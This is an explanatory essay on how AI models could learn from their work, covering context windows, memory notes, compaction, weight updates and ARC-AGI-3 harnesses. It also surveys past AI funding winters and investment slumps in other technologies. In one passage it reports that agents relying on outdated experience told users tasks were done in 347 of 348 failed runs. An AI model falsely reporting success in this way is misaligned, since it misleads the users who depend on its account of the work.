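A chatbot can follow a conversation because its software sends the model the whole conversation with every new message. This text is the model's context, and the context window is the most text the model can accept. The model computes each reply from the context and its weights, but replying doesn't change the weights. The next session starts with the same weights and an empty context.

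Developers freeze the weights deliberately. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that if feedback from users changed a model, malicious users could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably make it lose its original training. When Claude seems to remember a user, it is reading from a separate database of earlier chats.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from their work, describes such learning as:

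(new weights, new storage) = U(old weights, old storage, experience)

Storage is everything the software keeps outside the weights, and U is the procedure that updates the two. Changing the weights is the only one of the four main remedies that doesn't rely on storage alone:

| Remedy | What it stores, and where | How the model recalls it | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context | Intermediate results for every token, in chip memory | Compares each new token with earlier ones | Chip memory | Text beyond the window disappears |
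| Notes and retrieval | Facts and lessons as text, in files or a database | Software finds relevant notes and adds them to the context | Extra model calls to write notes | Notes are outdated or fit a different task |
| Summarising and pruning | A shorter version of earlier work, in the context | Reads the summary with each request | Extra model calls to write summaries | The summary omits something important |
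| Changing the weights | Patterns from recent work, in the weights | Uses them directly | Extra training, perhaps for each user | New learning damages old abilities |

### Longer context windows

For each token, every layer of a Transformer computes keys and values. The model compares a new token with the earlier keys to decide which values to use. Keeping these numbers in memory saves recomputing them, but takes up space:

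bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The formula multiplies by 2 because the model stores both keys and values. The heads are sets of keys and values that work in parallel. *KV-LTM* (2026) applies the formula to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes. A million tokens would take 328 gigabytes, more than the memory of four H100s, compared with about 4 megabytes as plain text.

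Newer designs need much less memory. DeepSeek-V3 stores one compressed set of numbers per layer instead of separate keys and values. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B keeps a full record in only 16 of its 64 layers, according to *Minima-KV* (2026), and a fixed-size summary in the rest. For comparison, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives figures for the older Llama 2 13B. The table shows how much memory a million tokens would take in each design, although some of these models cannot accept that many.

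| Model | Bytes per token | Storage for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 819,200 | 819 GB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 327,680 | 328 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 type | 70,272 | 70 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65,536 | 66 GB, plus the fixed summaries |

A lab with a fixed number of chips could therefore serve several times as many long conversations with a newer design. But labs normally choose the design before the main training run. With an existing model, they can still store each number in one byte instead of two, which halves the memory the numbers take up, at some risk to accuracy.

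### Lessons from earlier tasks

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that write themselves notes. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded and writes short lessons from it, even if it failed. The software stores these lessons in a database. Before the next task, it finds the lessons most similar to the new request and adds them to the agent's instructions.

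The table shows success rates for two Google models on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software bugs.

| Test | Model | No memory | With lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% |

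Flash with memory beat the stronger Pro model without it on WebArena's websites, but on the software bugs, memory closed less than a quarter of the gap between the two models. Memory probably helps more on WebArena because the same few websites keep coming up, so what the model learns about a shop's menus is useful again.

Memory also made repeated attempts more useful. On WebArena's shopping tasks, taking the best of five attempts raised Flash's score from 49.7% to 55.1% with lessons, but only from 39.0% to 42.2% without them. The lessons helped even though the model that judged the attempts was right only 72.7% of the time, and varying its accuracy between 70% and 90% made little difference.

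Lessons an agent has learned can hurt its performance when its environment changes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task on a simple calendar, to-do or mail service, then changed one detail without telling them. For instance, priority 1 might go from the highest priority to the lowest. When the documentation didn't explain what the numbers meant, agents succeeded 63% of the time without experience, 100% with up-to-date experience and 23% with outdated experience.

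Better documentation did not solve the problem. Even with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded on at most 49% of tasks, compared with at least 88% for agents without experience. The experienced agents rarely looked anything up, and in 347 of 348 failed runs they told the user the task was done. Checking the stored result afterwards worked but more than doubled the number of model calls. Most of the six models tested were small and cheap, so frontier models may check more often.

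An agent can also apply a correct lesson to the wrong task. *STRATA* (2026) describes a science game that an agent without memory solved. When a memory system retrieved instructions for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal, the agent followed them and scored −100. Detailed instructions are more useful than general advice when they fit the task, but more harmful when they don't. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found the same kind of mistake in programming agents, which sometimes followed familiar routines that broke the new task's requirements.

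### Summaries and playbooks

When a context gets too long, the software can replace it with a summary that the model writes, a method called compaction. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail. In one run, a model repeatedly rewrote its accumulated notes. After 60 steps, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the model's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut them to 122 tokens and its accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored without notes.

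Their own system, ACE, keeps a "playbook" of separate entries that it never rewrites all at once, and records how often each entry helped or did harm. After each task, a model suggests a few new entries, and ordinary software adds them and removes duplicates. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps such as email, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.5% without anyone providing correct answers.

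Without correct answers, the method needs other reliable feedback, such as an error message from a program. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the answers on a test of labelling financial documents, the playbook lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. Long playbooks cost less than their length suggests, because providers can reuse stored keys and values. In a test with GPT-5.1, this reuse cut the cost of input tokens by 82.6%.

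### Memory systems against a plain long context

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested ACE and other systems on six kinds of work, including disease forecasting and searching an unfamiliar database. Each task is a series of problems with a hidden pattern. Asawa and colleagues ran every system with and without access to its earlier work and measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

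gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

These are the results for systems that used GPT-5.4:

| Memory system | Gain | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which retrieves ten relevant memories | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with compaction | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| A notepad that the model edits | 7.8% | $14.30 |

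Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved the largest gain, 25.4%, with its whole history in context. Asawa and colleagues conclude that this simple approach beats dedicated memory systems, but with GPT-5.4 it only tied with Mem0, and the margins of error are wide. The tests also favour keeping the whole history in context because each covers only tens of problems. *EvoMemBench* (2026) compared 15 memory methods with long contexts and found that memory helped most on difficult tasks and when the context was too short. The history of a real job that lasted months would exceed any current context window.

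Asawa and colleagues also tested forgetting by changing the environment partway through, for example by renaming the tables in a database. On the first problem after each change, only knowledge from earlier versions could help. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its whole history gained almost nothing on these problems. Both mostly learned about the current version and failed to carry that knowledge to the next.

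### ARC-AGI-3

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games, differed because the two test harnesses let it retain different information. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carried forward only the notes Astra wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and used OpenAI's compaction in longer games.

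The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different reasoning settings, so it is fairer to compare the harnesses at the same setting:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
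| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Memory mattered more than reasoning effort in these games. Astra scored 34 points higher using the Provider Adapter with no reasoning than using the standard harness at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, probably because Astra didn't have to work out the same game repeatedly.

An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown the same problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the text passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as many output tokens.

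During a pullback, a lab could not expect another gain like this from adding the same features to its products. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex already keep that reasoning, so the standard harness removed something the models relied on. ARC Prize still has a good reason to use this harness, because a minimal one allows fair comparisons between companies.

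The better model probably mattered at least as much as memory. Astra scored 62.7% without the extra memory, while Sol scored 38.3% with it, although on a different set of games. Some news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage made this mistake.

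ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model learns the rules of a game while playing it. A high score doesn't mean the model would play its hundredth game better because of the first 99.

### Changing the weights during use

The most direct way to make a model learn from its work is to fine-tune it on that work every night. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning badly damages older abilities because the same weights support many abilities. Researchers described the problem in 1989 and have since found ways to reduce it, such as mixing in old examples or training a small set of added weights while keeping the original ones fixed.

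Test-time training updates a model's weights while it reads. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), the model continues training on next-token prediction using the text in its context, so its weights store a compressed version of that text that loses some details, as human memory does. Ordinary training prepares a model to work well without further updates. The paper therefore makes the original training imitate later use by updating the model on each training text, then adjusting its starting weights so that such updates help more.

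Google's Titans design gives a model a separate small network as its memory. As text arrives, the network tries to predict the value that goes with each key, and larger errors cause larger changes:

new memory = (1 − forgetting rate) × old memory + correction for the error

Surprising information therefore leaves a stronger trace, while older information gradually fades. *Nested Learning* (2025), also from Google, uses several levels of memory that change at different speeds, so fast levels can take in new information while slow ones protect older knowledge. It also examines how to adapt an existing model so it can keep learning, which would matter most to a lab that could not train a new one.

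Published tests of these designs used models far smaller than frontier ones. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that learning in the weights may be close, but notes that no frontier model had it at the time of writing. Offering every customer a separate version would also be expensive. At 2 bytes per weight, a full copy of a model with 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes. Changing only 1% of the weights would reduce the extra storage to 1.4 gigabytes per customer.

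### Is the lack of learning the main limit on usefulness?

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls continual learning "a huge bottleneck". He argues that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice. He says models can't do this and that written instructions are a poor substitute, like teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, then giving the next student notes on what went wrong.

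Patel also wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement he and the agent had made together because its summary left out the reason for it. In the essay, which Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) published in June, he predicted that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped completely. Two Anthropic researchers had told him that such jobs could be automated within five years even without further progress.

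In a reply to the essay, Ryan Greenblatt agreed that widespread automation would need better AI, but thought reinforcement learning could eventually resemble the way people learn at work. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he saw these as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He also thought something other than learning limited models' performance on most useful tasks.

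An author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, gave a 50% chance that models would learn on the job as well as people by the end of 2028. Patel's own estimate was 2032. The earlier date depends on AI greatly speeding up AI research, which a shortage of compute could prevent.

Others doubt that models need to change their weights. *When Memories Get Good* argues that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could achieve much the same result. Mowshowitz writes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that once he has worked out how to make AI do a task, the problem is solved for good. A company could likewise write good instructions once and give them to every copy of a model.

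Patel's claim about usefulness now looks too strong. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose ninefold in the first ten months of 2026, so customers evidently found its models worth paying for despite their poor memory. But the weakness he described remains. *Continual Learning Exam* tests frozen models on 120 series of professional assignments, each with five levels that build on earlier work. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished only 23.3% of the series. Some of those failures may be due more to hard assignments than to poor memory.

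Labs spend heavily on teaching models specific skills before release. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that this training would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job. A funding pullback would make learning on the job more valuable, because a lab whose models could do it could spend less on training them to use Excel or a web browser.

### What memory could add during a plateau

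A fixed model can accumulate useful experience, but the evidence covers short periods. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which models repeatedly rewrote their stored notes. The notes helped at first, but eventually made the models perform worse than they did with no memory. *LifeMem* (2026) found that a growing, unorganised memory led agents to retrieve irrelevant experience. Grouping similar experiences reduced the damage, so better organisation may let the gains last longer.

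The gains carry over to new tasks that involve similar problems. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), lessons from failures on 16 tasks raised success on 86 unseen tasks by 9 to 17 points. They did not help where the new tasks lacked the kind of failure that the lessons addressed.

Results in scientific research are more mixed. In *RecurSciBench* (2026), experience from one field sometimes helped in another, but one system did worse overall with experience from any of six sources. Another system had learned to prefer the simplest of several nearly equal solutions, and then removed variables that a new task needed.

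Memory would therefore probably help models more with particular jobs than with general ability. During a plateau, an agent could become much better at maintaining one company's software while the best scores on new, unrelated problems hardly changed. *LifeMem* also found larger gains for weaker models, so memory might do more to help cheap models catch up than to improve the best ones. But *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that playbooks written with a strong model work less well in a weak one, so switching to a cheaper model would waste some accumulated experience.

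Labs and their customers could keep improving notes, retrieval and compaction without a large training run. More compact context storage and most forms of test-time training usually have to be designed into a model from the start. In a Tightening or a Freeze, a lab could include them in its next training run without making that run larger. In a Crash, it could develop them on small models and try to adapt its existing frontier model to use them, but it might not learn whether they work at full scale until funding returned.

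## What earlier funding cuts did to AI research

AI researchers have lost much of their funding twice before, in periods now called AI winters, usually dated 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993. These periods show which work continued, which stopped, and how long the money took to return, but not what happens when a lab loses a large training run, because nobody trained giant models then.

### Machine translation after 1966

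Hutchins (1996) notes that the US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had paid for research on computer translation for about a decade before they asked for a review. Most accounts put the total at about $20 million. The review committee, ALPAC, concluded in *Language and Machines* (1966) that no computer had translated a general scientific text without human help and that none would do so soon.

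Hutchins wrote that machine translation then came "to a virtual end" for over a decade, according to Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*. The translation company Pangeanic considers the report's effect exaggerated, since some American projects continued, including one at Wayne State University. But Nelson (1967) found projects at only a small number of American institutions soon after the report came out, so some sponsors had probably lost interest already. The disappointing results clearly came before the cuts.

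### Britain and DARPA in the 1970s

In Britain, the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill whether AI deserved support. His survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, described how the field looked to a lay person after two months of reading and talking to researchers. Lighthill backed industrial automation and computer models of the brain, but opposed ambitious attempts to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence. The Council published the survey in 1973 with replies from four other researchers.

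One of the four was Donald Michie, who ran Britain's leading AI laboratory at Edinburgh. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that the Council commissioned the survey to justify withdrawing Michie's funding. If so, the Council decided on the cut before it had the survey's verdict, and the survey is weak evidence that poor results caused the cut.

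Some histories also blame Lighthill for cuts in the United States, but those began earlier. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, was the most important American funder of AI. In 1970, during the Vietnam War, Congress barred the Defense Department from doing basic research. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that Congress dropped the ban a year later but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply. Adjusted for inflation, DARPA's budget fell from 1970 to 1976.

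George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, complained that AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon". During his two years in charge, the agency's computing budget stayed flat while the share for basic research fell from about 60% to 40%, which cut basic research funding by about a third before inflation. DARPA also stopped funding speech recognition because the projects had missed their targets. The other cuts were due more to politics than to poor results. The computing office's budget was lowest in 1979 and recovered to $82 million by 1982.

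### Expert systems and Lisp machines

The boom of the 1980s centred on expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists. The best-known was XCON, which began with 480 rules. The computer maker DEC used it to turn customers' orders into working configurations. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, according to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*.

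By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. At an assumed $150,000 each, the staff cost about $9 million a year, so the systems still paid for themselves if DEC's claim was right. Most companies had less to save and struggled to find people with the skills to maintain the software they had bought to replace experts.

Many of these programs were written in Lisp, a programming language popular with AI researchers, and ran on expensive computers designed for it. The market for these machines began to collapse in 1987 as ordinary workstations became more powerful. Customers also wanted AI software that ran on common machines. General Motors, an investor in the expert-system company Teknowledge, insisted on programs written in C, a more widely used language, but Teknowledge's contract with DARPA did not allow it to spend the agency's money on converting its software.

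In this case, the products failed and sales slumped before investors stopped backing new companies. Teknowledge and its rival IntelliCorp survived by going back to building custom systems for individual clients.

### Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation

Japan's government began its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason and understand language. By common estimates, it spent about $400 million over ten years. Funding lasted until the project ended in 1992, so an early cut doesn't explain why it failed to put Japan ahead of the United States.

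The American response was DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which spent $1 billion from 1983 to 1993. It was supposed to combine better chips, new computer designs and AI software into intelligent machines, including a self-driving military vehicle.

In late 1985, Congress ordered automatic spending cuts to reduce the federal deficit. Strategic Computing had asked for $142 million for 1986 but could use only $104 million. The cut fell mostly on hardware. Funding for new computer designs dropped from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million, while AI funding fell only 8%, from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, and recovered the next year.

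Stephen Squires, who managed the hardware work, chose to protect prototype machines. He cut spending on them by less than 4% and on everything else, including programming tools and general software, by 86%. DARPA also bought fewer of the new machines, so researchers wrote less software for them. The computers later proved very hard to program, partly because of their designs and perhaps also because of the missing tools.

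A lab that protected its final training run by cutting experiments would be making a similar choice.

The deeper cuts to AI came after Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office in September 1987. He thought AI lacked the ideas and computing power it needed, and compared spending more on it to rowing to the moon. Funding for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle but gave more money to speech recognition and Carnegie Mellon University's NavLab, another self-driving project.

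Some people involved in Strategic Computing blame the 1986 budget cuts for its failure to achieve more. This is more convincing for hardware than for AI software, which lost little money that year. The original goal was to build expert systems with 30,000 rules, but by 1987, while the work still had funding, the goal was down to 10,000. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, also suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature.

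| What lost funding | Who stopped paying | Amount, where known | How long funding stayed low | What failed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1966 | US defence, science and intelligence agencies | About $20 million spent before the report | Over a decade | Results |
| British AI, 1973 | Science Research Council | Unknown | About a decade | Disputed |
| DARPA computing research, 1970s | DARPA | Basic research fell from 60% to 40% of a flat budget | Until about 1982 | Mostly political support |
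| Expert systems and Lisp machines, from 1987 | Investors and corporate customers | Unknown | The market did not recover in its old form | Results |
| AI in Strategic Computing, from 1987 | DARPA | From $47 million to less than $31 million | About three years for the basic programme | Results |
| Fifth Generation, 1992 | Japanese government | About $400 million over ten years | No comparable successor | Results |

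DARPA restored much of the funding for its basic AI programme for 1991, but the wider field took far longer to recover, so the end date of an AI winter depends on which funder's spending is measured.

### Did AI research really shrink?

Haigh argues that the first AI winter never happened. Membership of the main American professional group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, during the supposedly worst years. He thinks a few famous laboratories suffered most, and that their researchers later wrote the memoirs and gave the speeches that shaped how people remember the decade.

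His figures are good evidence that interest in AI kept growing, but weaker evidence that research did, because someone can join a society without having a grant or a computer to work on. The field could easily have gained members while its best-funded projects shrank.

Accounts of the second winter agree more. Attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986, reached its low around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. Grants became harder to get, so there were fewer openings for graduate students and young researchers.

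Even then, part of the apparent decline came from relabelling. Companies called their rule-based software "business logic", and neural network researchers often described their work as machine learning or pattern recognition. Universities kept teaching AI. The slump was not worldwide, since funding and publications in South Korea both rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### What advanced anyway

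In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on backpropagation, a method for training neural networks with several layers. It works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much each weight contributed to that error. Small demonstrations were enough to show that the method worked.

Backpropagation appeared at the height of the expert-system boom, when AI as a whole was not short of money. But neural network research was in a winter of its own. An influential book had exposed the limits of single-layer networks in 1969, and by the 1980s AI textbooks hardly mentioned neural networks. Backpropagation's development shows that an unfashionable idea can progress without much support from the leading laboratories.

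Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced LSTM, the network design that Transformers later displaced, in 1997, when AI conferences were still shrinking. They tested it mainly on small artificial problems that needed no special computers. Judea Pearl's work on reasoning with probabilities, which he published as a book in 1988, was mostly mathematical and also needed little equipment.

Statistical speech recognition was much more expensive and survived because IBM wanted new uses for its large computers. Researchers there stopped writing rules about language and calculated which words were likely to follow one another. Much of their data came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had typed up for its defense in antitrust cases. By 1984, the system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe took all night to process one sentence.

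So speech research continued while DARPA was not funding it. In 1978 and 1979, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and MIT also found that the sounds of speech were easier to analyse than they had thought, and DARPA resumed funding speech research under its Strategic Computing program. In 1987, Carnegie Mellon had a system that recognised 1,000 words with 95% accuracy, though it needed ten seconds to process each second of speech.

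IBM also paid for Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The machine used 480 custom chess chips and could examine about 200 million positions a second. A university would have struggled to pay for it, but IBM could afford it and benefited from the publicity.

Bell Labs, the research arm of a telephone company, funded neural networks for practical uses. It trained them to read handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, and by 1996 commercial machines used the technology to read cheques.

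The AI research that survived the cuts was either cheap enough for a few researchers to test on ordinary computers or useful to a company with other income. Large projects that had to combine many unfinished technologies did worst. DARPA's planned general-purpose expert system needed better software, faster computers and customers at the same time, and losing any one of them made the others less useful.

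### How funding and progress returned

Funding first recovered without a major breakthrough in AI, largely because governments feared foreign competition. Robert Kahn agreed to run DARPA's computing office in 1979 only if its budget grew, and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project then helped him and others secure much more funding. Britain and Europe started their own programmes for similar reasons.

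The second recovery depended much more on computers getting cheaper. By about 1992, language researchers could afford machines with gigabytes of memory and no longer needed IBM's mainframes. By the end of the decade, home computers could transcribe continuous speech. Businesses and households had bought these machines for other purposes, so AI researchers benefited from improvements that other buyers had paid for.

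Neural networks remained a minority interest until 2012, when Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto easily won a leading image-recognition contest. They trained their network in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Backpropagation had been available for 26 years, but computers had been too slow and image collections too small to show how well it could work.

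If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the same budget bought about 8,000 times as much in 2012 as in 1986. At the 30% annual growth assumed for a Freeze, the same increase would take 34 years. Researchers kept working on the ideas with small budgets during the winter, but they learned how valuable the ideas were only after computing became much cheaper.

### How far the comparison holds today

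AI companies now have many paying customers, which their predecessors lacked. Expert systems lost their funding after most buyers found them too hard to use. Anthropic's sales, by contrast, were still growing quickly in late 2026 and already paid for most of its research. A pullback that started with nervous lenders would be more like the budget cuts of 1986, which hurt projects regardless of how well they were doing. If customers also lost interest, the end of the expert-system boom would be a better comparison.

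Today's systems should also stay useful for longer. An expert system became inaccurate if nobody updated its rules when something changed, such as when DEC introduced a new computer. A trained model also becomes outdated, but it keeps its general abilities, and its owner can connect it to new documents without rewriting it.

Frontier AI research costs far more now than research did during the earlier cuts. Anthropic's compute for training, research and its own use of Claude cost about $33 million a day in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the entire ten-year budget of Strategic Computing would last a month, or about three months after adjusting for inflation. Researchers in 1990 could keep working on neural networks with a department's computer. After a new pullback, researchers could still find new methods that way, but they could not test them at the scale of a frontier model.

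Cheap chips from other industries may also help less next time. Sales of games and personal computers paid for much of the progress that ended the second winter. AI companies are now the main customers for the most advanced processors, so a long pullback would reduce the money for designing better ones.

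## How long other technologies stalled after investment fell

The research that lost funding in the AI winters cost little compared with building railways, telephone networks or power stations. Those industries, like AI today, had to spend enormous sums on equipment before they could earn much from it. When their funding fell, share prices, investment and the technology itself recovered at very different speeds.

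### British railways after 1847

British spending on new railways reached £43.9 million in 1847, or 7.3% of GDP. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) compares this to the United States spending about $1.1 trillion in 2009. Nearly all the railway money came from private investors.

Share prices fell long before spending did. The best-known index of railway shares dropped 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) attributes the drop mainly to bad forecasts, not to the accounting frauds that became famous afterwards. Promoters promised yearly revenue equal to about 10% of what a line cost to build. The new lines cost 50% to 100% more than promised and took in less, so their revenue was only about 2.5% to 5% of their cost, before running expenses.

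Railway shares rose somewhat after 1849 but remained a poor investment. By 1858 the average dividend on ordinary shares was 3.06%, about what a much safer government bond paid (Odlyzko, 2024, *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation*).

Annual investment in railways fell by 80% from its 1847 peak, to £9.0 million in 1856. Another mania, financed mostly between 1862 and 1866, involved about as much capital as the one in the 1840s, so by that measure investment took 15 to 19 years to recover. Annual investment may have taken longer to return to its 1847 level. Official figures show the railways' total capital growing by about £21 million a year from 1860 to 1865, half the 1847 rate, although they leave out some of the financing.

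The railways kept growing after investment fell. Parliament approved 4,538 miles of new line in 1846 and only 8 miles in 1850, but companies went on building what they had started, because a line had to be finished to earn even a little. The network grew from 3,945 miles in 1847 to 6,621 in 1850 and 10,433 in 1860. Total revenue tripled between 1847 and 1860. Revenue per mile fell by more than a quarter from 1845 to 1848 and did not pass its 1845 level until 1856, so traffic took about 11 years to catch up with the extra track.

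Railway investment returned because towns without a railway feared being left behind, and because financiers found new ways to raise money. Investors still distrusted ordinary shares, so railway contractors and their lawyers used bonds and preference shares, which pay out before ordinary shares do. They also concealed how much the companies were borrowing. Crashes followed in 1866 and 1867. The return of investment therefore did not show that new railways had become profitable.

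A smaller mania in the 1830s had a much shorter aftermath. Railway investment peaked at £11.0 million in 1839, fell to £4.8 million in 1843 and recovered to £13.1 million in 1845, six years after the peak. Odlyzko (2010) points out in *This time is different* that the lines from that mania eventually made money for their investors. Their success encouraged people to invest in the next mania.

### Telecoms after 2000

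In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid fibre-optic cable across the United States because they believed internet traffic was growing about tenfold a year. Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratory, checked the claim against the data he could find. He concluded in *Internet growth* that traffic on the main American networks was roughly doubling each year. He counted any growth between 70% and 150% as a doubling.

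The belief came from real growth in 1995 and 1996, when traffic doubled every three or four months and grew about a hundredfold in two years. People kept quoting that rate after growth had slowed. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994, it would have reached 250 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. In his slides, *Internet growth myths*, Odlyzko estimates that it reached 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month, about ten thousand times less.

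Overestimating traffic growth can leave a long glut of capacity. If a company builds for three years of tenfold annual growth, or 1,000 times current traffic, but traffic only doubles each year, the network takes ten years to fill.

Cheaper capacity did not speed up traffic growth much, at least on one well-documented link. Traffic from the United States to the Swiss academic network grew by a steady 88% a year from 1996 to early 2001. When the network tripled the link's capacity in late 1998, traffic rose only briefly above that trend, even though the link had been badly congested. Users needed time to find new things to do with the internet. Odlyzko predicted that the glut would take a long time to absorb and that slow connections to homes and offices would become the main limit.

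The financial damage lasted a long time. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest network owners, went bankrupt in 2002. The Nasdaq share index took 15 years to regain its peak of March 2000, and the share price of Cisco, the leading maker of internet equipment, took more than 25 years to regain its own. American telecom companies roughly halved their capital spending between 2000 and 2003, and two decades after the peak they were still spending less than in 2000.

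Internet use kept growing after investment fell. Buyers acquired bankrupt networks cheaply, and much of the fibre went unused for years. Better equipment also let each strand carry many more signals, in different colours of light, which prolonged the glut but made long-distance capacity very cheap. Home broadband, streaming video and cloud computing eventually used much of that capacity. Arab News' *The AI bubble's shaky math* (2025) notes that the fibre from those years still works. Progress here stayed rapid despite low investment because each dollar bought more capacity every year.

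### Reactors, Moon landings and processor speeds

American utilities ordered dozens of nuclear reactors in the early 1970s, then cancelled nearly all those ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity grew less than they had forecast, interest rates rose, and delays and stricter safety rules made plants far more expensive. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 deepened the decline, but new orders had nearly stopped before then.

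Even so, nuclear electricity generation nearly tripled between 1979 and 2000. Utilities finished plants already under construction and learned to run their reactors about 90% of the time instead of about 60%. Gains of this kind are limited, since no reactor can run more than 100% of the time, but developers could get similar gains from existing AI models for some years after they stopped building larger ones.

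The stall in nuclear construction has not really ended in the United States. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia opened in 2023 and 2024, but they were years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, the same problem that stopped construction in the 1970s. China kept building reactors with strong state support.

Crewed spaceflight lost much of its funding even though it had succeeded. NASA received more than 4% of American federal spending in 1966, when it was preparing to land astronauts on the Moon, and about 1% by the mid-1970s. The government cancelled the last three planned landings and stopped making the Saturn V rocket. Astronauts last walked on the Moon in December 1972. The government was the programme's only customer and mainly wanted to beat the Soviet Union, and after it did, nobody else would pay for more landings.

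NASA's budget has never returned to its 1966 level after inflation. Restarting was harder than continuing would have been, because suppliers closed their production lines and engineers took other jobs. Satellites and robotic probes kept improving. Rockets became much cheaper after SpaceX, whose customers included satellite owners, began landing its boosters in 2015 and reusing them in 2017. Cheaper launches helped revive plans to return to the Moon, but only after half a century.

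Processor clock speeds stalled for a different reason. A processor's clock sets how many steps it can take each second. The clock speeds of the fastest common desktop processors rose more than a hundredfold between 1990 and 2004, from about 33 million steps a second to 3.8 billion. Over the next two decades, they rose by a factor of only 1.6, to about 6 billion.

Heat was the main obstacle. The power a chip uses is roughly:

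power ∝ voltage² × clock speed

For decades, smaller transistors could run at lower voltages, so engineers could raise the clock speed without making the chip much hotter. By about 2005 they could no longer lower the voltage much without transistors leaking current. If doubling the clock speed then required 20% more voltage, the chip would use about 2.9 times as much power (1.2² × 2).

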